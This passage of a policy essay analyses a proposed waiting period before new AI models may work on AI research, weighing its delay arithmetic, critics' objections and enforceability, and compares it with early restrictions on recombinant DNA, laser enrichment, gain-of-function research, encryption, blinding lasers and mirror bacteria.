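| 14 days | about 125 days | about 69 days |
| 60 days | 140 days | 100 days |
| 90 days | 150 days | 120 days |

A 60-day wait adds only 20 days in the first case because the old model keeps working. In the second case it adds 40 days. As long as the old model can't finish the successor during the wait, the delay is:

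waiting period × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If the new model were no faster than the old one, the wait would add no time. If it were 100 times as fast, it could build a successor in less than two days without the rule, but would need about 61 days with it. The rule is attractive as an early restriction because it has the greatest effect in the situation that people fear most, and legislators don't need to know whether METR's figure should be 1.3 or 3. If AI contributes little to the research, they will have delayed the research only slightly.

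How people use the extra days also matters. Under Anthropic's rule, the new model can work on safety from the first day while the old model continues the capability research. Safety researchers get the better tool first, though only by two weeks.

The example leaves out many things, including the training run, which may take weeks on a given number of chips no matter who designed it. A company could schedule this run during the waiting period and lose less time than the table shows.

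Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used a more detailed model. They estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the longer delays rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

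Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Other research continues in the meantime, so Lifland's group estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure they think is slightly low. If they are roughly right, a brief wait that applies to every model matters more than one long delay.

### Is the waiting period too short?

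Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, said nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams. Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14-day rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes people have six more generations of models before they lose control, in which case the rule would gain them 6 × 14 = 84 days.

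Even that may overstate the delay, because Häggström assumes no progress happens during the wait. If the old model keeps working and each new model is 1.5 times as fast as the last, each wait adds less than 5 days, and six waits add 28 days.

Amodei replies that an agency could lengthen the wait, and he calls Anthropic's own rule a first small step. But a waiting period limits only how soon a new model can contribute, not how much better each model is than the last. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would rather pause AI research now and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If he is right about the time needed, a wait of 60 or even 90 days is far too short, although he still supports it as a first step.

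A company might also avoid the rule by training a series of slightly better models instead of one much better one, and arguing that none had "significantly greater capabilities" than the one before. A law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best model that had already completed its waiting period. The small improvements would then add up until the rule applied to one of the models.

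Two other researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, object to regulating models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so official approval might only make dangerous work look respectable. This is a serious problem for another of Amodei's proposals, which would block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. It is less of a problem for a waiting period, which applies whether or not the tests find a danger, so the regulator doesn't have to certify that anything is safe.

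### Is it too strong?

Republican leaders oppose any binding rules. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress is less qualified than the companies to understand the technology and that he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary. President Trump said the companies would police each other because their own survival was at stake.

Companies have reason to avoid disasters, but also to keep up with their competitors. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A company that waits 90 days when its competitors don't could quickly lose its lead. That is a good reason not to rely on voluntary waits,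 but a weak objection to a law that applies to every leading company. OpenAI has also called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety aren't put at a disadvantage, although it did not endorse Amodei's waiting period in the proposals that Business Standard describes.

A national law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the law delayed each generation of AI by 20 days, it would use up six months of that lead after nine generations.

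The waiting period would also delay useful technology. A company could still sell its new model, and scientists could still use it for medical research, but the models after it would arrive later. Those models might help scientists find treatments for diseases, and patients would have to wait longer for those treatments.

Opponents can fairly point out that nobody has shown any harm from AI-assisted AI research, and that even METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. A ban on all such research would be hard to justify on this evidence. A waiting period is easier to defend because it does little harm if the fear is mistaken, though it would be harder to defend if the agency kept extending it without new evidence.

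### Can anyone police it inside a company?

A leading model normally runs on servers that its developer owns or rents, so records can show who used it and when, but it's harder to tell why. If an engineer asks the new model to fix an error in the training code, the repair might make the next model safer, more capable, or both. Under Anthropic's rule, only safety work may start immediately, so a company under pressure would have a strong incentive to call its research safety work.

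The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that written reports would be enough. He thinks a company could easily game a required risk assessment, and that Anthropic has already shown it will write one document for the law and another for its real decisions. Amodei would also require companies to host outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do this voluntarily, but thezvi finds that they haven't given evaluators all of that access, partly to protect trade secrets. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

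These problems seem manageable for a waiting period. An evaluator can tell that capability researchers used a model on day 20 of a 60-day wait without understanding any trade secrets. A law could make the check easier by letting only a named safety team use the new model during the wait. Many employees would also know which model they were using, so a company would find it hard to keep a violation secret if the law protected whistleblowers. But evaluators would still struggle to catch someone who asked the new model for ideas under the pretext of safety work and passed them on to colleagues.

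Lifland's group instead favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could measure this without deciding whether each task was for safety, though they would still have to separate research from the computing that serves customers.

Khanna's criminal penalties for disabling logs would make either rule easier to enforce. They might also make employees afraid to report an honest mistake, so legislators would need to define the offence carefully.

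### A rule written by an incumbent

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out. Trent (2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei's September essay in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that the word "frontier" works like a moat.

This objection is weaker against the waiting period than against most regulation. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company could use its own models however it liked. Delaying the leaders would also help their competitors catch up. Requiring a licence to train models, as Khanna's bill would, is more likely to protect large companies. But Khanna says he based his bill on talks with AI safety groups, including METR, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

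Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses controlling the officials who could stop a company's work. Amodei does ask for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions to block a model. Such a process is sensible, especially after the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, when the government gave the company no details of its concern. An agency that could extend a waiting period indefinitely would need similar limits.

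Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, has a better reason to distrust Anthropic. He agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei now says promoting his proposals will be one of his top priorities, and that states should be free to pass stronger rules. Bullock doubts this and suggests writing the bill Amodei describes to see whether Anthropic supports it.

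Anthropic's motives are a reason to read any such bill closely, but they don't affect the calculations behind a waiting period. Critics like Lifland who think Anthropic should stop much sooner also support a waiting period.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any law to ban or slow recursive self-improvement. In September, Khanna had announced his bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced one to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei had published only an outline, which a member of Congress would have to turn into a bill.

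The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, but Trump will still be president and can veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a law on recursive self-improvement will need either his signature or many Republican votes.

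## What happened when other dual-use techniques were restricted early?

Legislators who want to slow recursive self-improvement can look at earlier attempts to restrict a technique while its dangers were still mostly guesses. Six well-known cases range from gene splicing in the 1970s to mirror bacteria today. They aren't a representative sample, because histories of regulation rarely include techniques that nobody tried to restrict. In some of the six, people feared an accident more than misuse, but they still had to decide whether to restrict the technique before there were any known victims.

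### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different organisms, which gave them a new way to study genes and perhaps to make medicines. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two rings of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that after Boyer described the work at a conference that June, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." After that conference, Fredrickson became head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

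Nobody had misused recombinant DNA when biologists began to worry about it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*, researchers were terrified that they might accidentally create diseases that would infect laboratory workers and then spread. The worry went back to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after other biologists objected. The historian Yi (2025) describes the experiments that Mertz and another student planned as a catalyst for fear and excitement among biologists.

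Scientists who met in 1973 already had some reassuring evidence. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the scientists saw no sign that it had affected cancer rates, though they knew they would need a fuller study to be sure.

The restriction of recombinant DNA research began in July 1974, when Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they didn't already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They were therefore relying on expert judgement, but they were also proposing to stop some of their own work, which makes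 their warning more credible than a complaint about a competitor.

Every laboratory observed the pause, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). But in the same period, the NIH shared samples of hybrid viruses with outside researchers who agreed in writing to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke the agreement.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

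- For minimal risk, the ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory were enough, such as no eating, drinking or smoking.
- For low risk, researchers also had to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth and use safety cabinets for work that created a spray.
- For moderate risk, they needed gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, and microbes that did not multiply well outside it.
- For high risk, they needed air locks, showers, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested microbes whose growth they could confine to the laboratory.

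Some experiments remained off limits, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The statement also said that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more. Only four or five participants voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

The National Institutes of Health (1976) turned the Asilomar statement into stricter guidelines, which its own laboratories and anyone it funded had to follow. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because the agency could revise them more easily than a law.

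The threat of losing funding gave the guidelines some force, even abroad. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried the technique without authorisation on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. The NIH penalised him by restricting his grants for three years.

Revising the guidelines still took a long time. The NIH first relaxed them substantially in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had done no harm. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the agency's advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the main problem may have been the lack of a clear process for revising the guidelines promptly, more than the strictness of the first version. He estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. Fredrickson adds that the Asilomar rules made the actual risks harder to determine, because they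 severely limited the experiments that could have revealed them.

Politics also contributed to the relaxation. The young biotechnology industry wanted fewer controls, and governments worried about falling behind other countries. In Britain, where trade unions representing laboratory workers had seats on the advisory committee, policy differed from American policy until about 1978 and then became similar.

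The rules probably didn't prevent any harm. By 1995, biologists had done millions of these experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health. But Fredrickson thinks it is unfair to judge Asilomar by dangers that never appeared, since nobody could have known in 1975 that they wouldn't. He would also exclude the enormous benefits the technique has brought since. Given what people knew then, a delay of two or three years to find out whether the experiments were dangerous seems reasonable.

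### Laser enrichment of uranium

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and some bombs need. Most enrichment plants use centrifuges to increase this share. Laser enrichment uses light tuned to affect only one isotope. Physicists feared that the method would make plants smaller and more efficient, and so increase the risk that more countries would get nuclear weapons, according to Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing*. A smaller plant that used less electricity would also be easier to hide.

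International inspectors had found very small, undeclared laser enrichment experiments in Iran and South Korea. But nobody was known to have misused the newer laser process that GE-Hitachi, a nuclear company, wanted to use in North Carolina.

The physicists' signal was therefore mainly a forecast. In November 2010, the American Physical Society asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to include proliferation assessments in its licensing rules, according to the commission's *Francis Slakey on Behalf of the American Physical Society; Receipt of Petition* (2010). Anyone applying to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel would have had to assess whether the plant might help spread nuclear weapons. This mild proposal would not have banned anything. Nearly 2,400 people wrote in to support it, according to the society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation*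 (2013).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued GE-Hitachi's licence on 25 September 2012, while its staff were still reviewing the petition, according to a letter from the commission. It rejected the petition the following year. It said this was mainly because proliferation was already an important part of its process, and because the federal government had diplomats and intelligence agencies and so could judge the risk better than a company could (*Assessing NRC's Nonproliferation Efforts*, Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2013).

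The second reason is partly right, because a company can't know which governments are looking for a secret way to enrich uranium. But it does know its plant's size and electricity use, which a government would want to know before deciding how easily someone could hide a copy. The regulator could have asked for both.

In one small concession, the commissioners told staff to check periodically whether the rules were strong enough for enrichment technologies that the agency had not licensed before (Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*).

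GE-Hitachi never built the plant. Global Laser Enrichment, which holds the technology and now belongs to the Australian firm Silex and the Canadian firm Cameco, applied in 2025 for a licence for a different plant, in Kentucky. The process is not known to have helped anyone build a weapon, but this is weak evidence that the refusal was right, because there has been no commercial plant for anyone to copy and a secret one would be hard to detect.

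### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters said the experiments would help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Critics said the same knowledge could help someone start a pandemic, and that the virus might escape from a laboratory. The Dutch group reported that ferrets did not die when they caught its virus through the air, so the altered virus differed from ordinary H5N1 in more than its ability to spread.

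In 2012, flu scientists voluntarily paused what is often called gain-of-function research, although nobody had misused it. They resumed about a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* treats this pause as the start of a series of US policies.

The US government stepped in after a series of safety lapses in the summer of 2014. Federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these near misses involved an experiment to make a pathogen more dangerous, but they showed that even good laboratories make mistakes, which is a reason to worry about the pathogens they keep.

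In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading through the air among mammals. The NIH halted 21 projects and later allowed about ten of them to continue. The restriction applied only to government money, so it did not bind privately funded laboratories.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review risky proposals case by case. The reviewers saw only a handful of projects over the next few years, partly because the definition of a risky proposal was narrow and the funding agencies decided which proposals to send them. Critics also objected that the reviews were secret. In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy that would cover more agencies and pathogens, and gave institutions a year to prepare.

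On 5 May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. He also ordered an end to funding for such research in China and other countries with inadequate oversight. That summer the NIH reportedly suspended dozens of studies. The deadline passed in September without a new policy, so scientists had to plan their work around rules that the government had promised to replace.

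It is difficult to say whether these restrictions prevented an outbreak, partly because some research continued under conditions that may not have been followed. In 2016, the NIH agreed with EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group, that the group's bat coronavirus experiments with partners in Wuhan fell outside the funding pause. It required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. The NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

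The viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the pandemic began. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the funding pause failed to stop a disaster. But it does show that the pause depended on predicting whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, which nobody could do reliably.

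### Encryption and intrusion software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century it mainly interested soldiers, diplomats and banks, but by the early 1990s anyone with a home computer could use strong encryption. This protected businesses and private citizens, but also made foreign messages harder for American intelligence agencies to read.

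The US government had long treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes because of its military and intelligence value, and it didn't need to show that anyone had misused a particular program. Officials also warned that criminals and terrorists would use encryption to hide their communications. American companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, though from 1992 officials readily approved software with keys of only 40 bits.

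A 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose an attacker can test a billion keys a second. The time needed to try them all is:

40-bit key: 1.1×10¹² ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes

128-bit key: 3.4×10³⁸ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 3.4×10²⁹ seconds, or about 10²² years

Even with the slower computers of the 1990s, attackers could break a 40-bit encryption key. In January 1997, a graduate student in California found one in three and a half hours with a network of about 250 computers.

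The controls were also easy to get around. Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended that the government relax the controls gradually. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, argued in court that the government had violated his freedom of speech by requiring a licence to publish his encryption code. A federal judge and then an appeals panel agreed with him, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case.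 The government removed most of the controls in January 2000, before the court had ruled again.

Some of the damage from export controls on encryption outlasted the controls. Companies had built weak "export" encryption into their products, and many never removed it. In 2015, 15 years after it was no longer needed, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it. The controls may have let intelligence agencies read messages for several more years, but the evidence for this is mostly secret. The harm to people who were trying to protect themselves is much better documented.

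By 2012, researchers had found European spyware on the devices of activists from Bahrain and other repressive countries. In December 2013, the Wassenaar countries therefore agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software", which avoids or defeats a device's defences to take data or change how programs run. The misuse of some products was already known, so this restriction was only partly early and had a stronger justification than the previous one. But it had a similar defect, because it covered much more than those products.

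In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export-control agreement, added controls on the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and on the technology for developing it, but not on the software itself. Security researchers use much of the same technology to find and report flaws. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement these controls in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Researchers feared they would need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in that company's software. That year HP withdrew from a contest in Japan in which hackers demonstrate flaws so that companies can fix them, and blamed the complexity of the export rules.

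The United States dropped its draft and asked the other countries to reopen the text. In December 2017 the countries exempted information exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The control had some effect on spyware companies. Italy withdrew one company's general export licence in 2016, and German prosecutors later charged managers of another with exporting spyware without permission. But governments continued to buy spyware from companies elsewhere. The 2017 amendments suggest that governments might have avoided much of the harm to defenders by consulting security researchers before agreeing the text.

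### Blinding laser weapons

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and guide bombs. By the 1980s, engineers could also build a portable laser that would permanently blind a soldier from a distance, silently and instantly.

No army was known to have used laser weapons to blind people on a large scale. The case for restricting them rested on forecasts of their effects and on weapons already being developed or marketed. Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the laws of war, held meetings where eye doctors, psychiatrists and weapons specialists examined the weapons' likely effects. By 1995, a Chinese company was advertising the ZM-87 blinding laser at arms fairs, and the United States was developing several such weapons of its own. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes that year.

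Sweden and Switzerland had been calling for a ban on blinding laser weapons since 1986, and the Red Cross campaigned for one. The Pentagon resisted at first but changed its policy in September 1995. The following month, governments meeting in Vienna added a ban to an existing treaty on conventional weapons. It came into force in July 1998, and more than 100 countries have since joined.

The ban forbids countries only to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye. It doesn't forbid research or production, and it doesn't cover lasers that blind someone by accident while doing another job, such as measuring the distance to a tank. Lasers that dazzle people temporarily are also legal. Armies could therefore keep every laser they already relied on.

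The United States cancelled its most advanced blinding weapon at about the time governments adopted the treaty banning blinding lasers, and China reportedly stopped making its own, the ZM-87, a few years later. In 2003, lasers from North Korea illuminated two American helicopters near the border, and American officials suspected a ZM-87. The crews were unhurt. There has been no known large-scale use of blinding lasers in war.

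The treaty may deserve less credit than this record suggests. Smoke and goggles can protect soldiers from some lasers, and a commander who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot him instead, so armies may have given up a weapon they did not much want. But companies had begun to sell blinding lasers, and the American programmes ended just as the ban arrived, so it seems likely that the treaty stopped at least some of these weapons from spreading.

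### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Scientists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium might be able to produce them cheaply.

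Nobody has ever made a mirror bacterium, so none has been misused. Scientists based their warning on an analysis of what might happen if somebody made one. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to attempts to create one on 12 December 2024 and published a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and the scientists feared that mirror bacteria would evade this recognition and cause disease in people, animals and plants, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

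Some of these scientists had worked towards creating mirror life and then decided against it. They did not believe that anyone was still trying, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. *Danger in the mirror* also discusses whether mirror bacteria would find enough to eat, since they could not digest many ordinary nutrients. According to the report, they could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could enable them to use others. Nobody can test this on mirror bacteria without creating the danger, so the argument has to rely on experiments with mirror molecules and on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria.

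The response so far has been voluntary. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. Neither step binds a government or a company. Scientists also met in Paris, in Manchester and at the US National Academies in 2025 to discuss what else to do.

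For mirror bacteria, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which it thinks could prepare the way for governments to act. Regulation of the technologies needed to build the bacteria would come later and require more discussion.

Researchers agree much more about mirror organisms than about the steps towards them. A mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would make mirror proteins, could help produce new medicines but would also bring a mirror cell closer. *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that *Nature* published a commentary in September 2025 asking whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. If scientists stop only at the last step, somebody may be able to take it quickly, but stopping much earlier means giving up medicines to avoid an organism that may be decades away.

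Few people could attempt to make mirror bacteria today, so their absence does not yet show that this restraint works. The restraint will be tested only when making them becomes cheaper and easier.

### How the six cases compare

| Case | Signal used | Form of rule | How easy to reverse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' judgement of possible accidents | Voluntary pause, then conditions on funding | Fairly easy, but major relaxation took until 1979 | No documented harm; research delayed by two or three years at most |
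| Laser enrichment | Forecast that the method would help spread nuclear weapons | None, as the regulator refused to require assessments | The regulator could still adopt the idea | First licensed plant never built; no known weapons use |
| Dangerous pathogens | Published experiments and unrelated laboratory accidents | Funding pause, then case-by-case review | Easy, and policy changed repeatedly | Benefit disputed; boundaries unclear |
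| Encryption and intrusion software | Intelligence value; later, known abuse of spyware | Export licences | Slow, with changes in 2000 and 2017 | Harm to defenders; security benefit disputed |
| Blinding lasers | Experts' forecasts and weapons already on sale | Treaty ban on use and transfer | Difficult, though a country can withdraw | No known large-scale use; armies may not have wanted them much |
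| Mirror bacteria | Scientific analysis of an organism nobody can make | Voluntary restraint by scientists and funders | Easy | Too early to judge |

The recombinant DNA rules and the ban on blinding lasers have the best claim to success, though nobody can prove that either prevented any harm. Both allowed most useful work to continue. Biologists could do most experiments if they took precautions, and armies could keep their laser rangefinders. Both restrictions also came early enough that few people had a product or a career to lose, and the people who understood the technique best helped set the limits.

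Encryption controls covered a tool that millions of people needed for their own protection and that anyone could copy. Officials designed the controls around the needs of intelligence agencies and changed them only after years of protest and litigation.

Making an early restriction easy to reverse doesn't seem to be enough for it to work well, or even always necessary. The laser treaty is hard to undo, but so far hardly anyone has wanted to undo it. The US government has changed its rules on dangerous pathogens several times without settling which experiments they should cover. A quick way to relax a rule helps most when the original fear may be exaggerated. Fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated, and a better process for revising the rules might have saved researchers a year or more.

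Restraint on mirror bacteria has the same advantages as the two successes, as long as it covers only the living organism. If it extends to mirror ribosomes and other molecules, it will affect research that people are already doing, and they will be harder to persuade.

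## Where does that experience not carry over to AI?

Since at least *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), people have asked which rules from nuclear technology, biology and cryptography would suit AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history alone. Critics of such comparisons say AI is too different, and six of the differences affect whether to restrict a technique early. All six are at least partly real, but earlier regulators faced some version of most of them.

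### Nobody has to buy anything physical

A country has to enrich uranium to build a uranium bomb, but a person may need only a few lines of code to use a new AI technique.

This is largely true of inventing a technique. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had adopted. The published experiments behind the transformer took about 4×10¹⁹ operations. At full speed, a single A100 chip could do that in about a day and a half:

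(4×10¹⁹) ÷ (1.9×10²⁰ per week) ≈ 0.21 weeks

About half of the 36 improvements would still have been possible if a law had limited researchers to eight H100s, a newer chip. However, Barnett counted only published experiments, omitting failed attempts and secretive companies' work. The computation used to develop new techniques has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Encryption was just as easy to copy as AI techniques are. The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes that export controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But determined users still got it, and they may have been the ones intelligence agencies worried about most.

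An encryption program runs on a home computer, but training a leading AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). A government could stop a company from using recurrent depth in a training run of that size, even though it can't stop anyone from reading about the technique. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to control AI more successfully than they controlled encryption, because AI depends on large data centres, huge investments and the government's goodwill.

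Controlling chips gives regulators much less control over how people use a finished model than over how it is trained, because a finished model can run on just a few chips. Anyone who has the weights can add tools or better prompts. The lack of a physical ingredient to regulate therefore matters little for a new architecture in the largest models, but a great deal for enhancements that need little computing power.

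### No separate harmful version exists

Governments could ban blinding lasers because a weapon designed to blind people is a different object from a laser rangefinder. Longer reasoning has no separate harmful version to ban, because the same training that helps a model plan a drug trial or repair a program also helps it attack a hospital's network.

The line between peaceful and dangerous uses was less clear in older fields than people now suppose. Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that nuclear technology does not divide neatly into the two. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where the line was, and that governments had to negotiate it.

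Gene splicing had no separate harmful version either, so the biologists at Asilomar sorted experiments by which DNA went into which microbe. Congress took a different approach to bomb-making instructions, eventually passing a law that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The first draft of the bill, which Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995 after the Oklahoma City bombing, would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions online.

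Lawmakers can often regulate by ingredients or intent when they can't regulate by technique. In AI, the "ingredient" might be the training data or the reward. MegaSyn, for example, began to design toxins once researchers rewarded it for toxicity. General techniques such as longer reasoning have no separate harmful version, but some specialised ones do. Whether a harmful version exists is mostly irrelevant for recurrent depth, where the main worry isn't what people use the model for.

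### The effect depends on the model

An AI technique may do little for one model and a lot for a larger one, whereas a centrifuge separates uranium in the same way every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2017, the factor is about 77.

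Most of the other changes in the same experiments helped models of every size about equally, though the largest model had only 29 million parameters. Multiplying the improvements' separate gains gave an expected combined gain of 21.7, but together they achieved only 7.9. A regulator who assumed that every harmless technique would become dangerous in a larger model, or in combination with others, would restrict far too much.

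New techniques can also make old models more capable. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls prompts and fine-tuning methods "capability keys", because people can share them online and use them to unlock abilities in models they have already downloaded. A model that passes its safety tests may therefore become dangerous a year later, when somebody invents a new prompt or fine-tuning method.

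Assessments of a technique's risk may change more often in AI than in earlier fields, because developers release more capable models several times a year. Earlier regulators had similar problems. A 40-bit encryption key was secure only until computers became fast enough to try every possible key. In biology, the effect of a genetic change depends on the virus, which is one reason officials found it so hard to decide which experiments the 2014 funding pause should cover.

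### The companies know more than the regulators

OpenAI employs the people who know most about Astra's design, and it has not publicly confirmed whether Astra uses recurrent depth. By contrast, governments employed most nuclear weapons experts from the start. The biologists who wrote the first rules on recombinant DNA did know more than any official, but they published their methods.

The history of encryption shows that officials can handle experts they don't employ badly. In the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. It also warned a professional society that a conference on cryptography would break arms-export rules, and Congress responded with hearings. In 1979 the agency began talking to academics instead, and they agreed on a limited security review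 of research. Vermeer writes that this consensus later collapsed, partly because companies felt excluded from decisions.

Several companies may also discover the same technique independently, in which case restricting one of them achieves little. Independent discovery is common in other fields too. Between 1961 and 1967, researchers at MIT, RAND and a British government laboratory separately developed the ideas behind TCP/IP, the internet's basic communication rules.

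Secrecy doesn't hold competitors back for long either. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that rivals would also stay close behind a secret AI project. Many AI techniques aren't secret. Barnett catalogued 17 improvements used in DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had invented only five of them.

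Governments have misjudged their rivals before. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the surprise at DeepSeek's cheap models with the shock at Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957.

Independent discovery and leaks are therefore good reasons for a rule to cover every leading developer, but they don't set AI apart from earlier technologies. AI may even be easier to monitor in one respect. Barnett thinks so few researchers can advance the frontier that other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. That advantage would disappear if AI systems did the research.

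### AI moves faster than the law

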